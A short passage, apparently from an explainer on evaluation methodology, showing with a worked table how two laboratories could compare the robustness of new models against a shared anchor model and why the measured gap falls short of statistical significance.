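To do better, A and B could adopt one perturbation set, one prompt path and one scoring rule, and keep the model they have both tested as an anchor. Suppose A then tests a new model X, B tests a new model Y, and each runs every prompt five times:

| | Fall for the anchor | Fall for the new model | Difference from the anchor |
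|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 4 points | 7 points (X) | 3 points |
| Laboratory B | 5 points | 6 points (Y) | 1 point |

Each fall has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If each laboratory's bias is the same for the anchor as for its new model, the results are comparable, and X's fall is 2 points larger than Y's. But the comparison uses four measurements, so the required gap is 2.4 points, and A and B still could not say which model is more robust.
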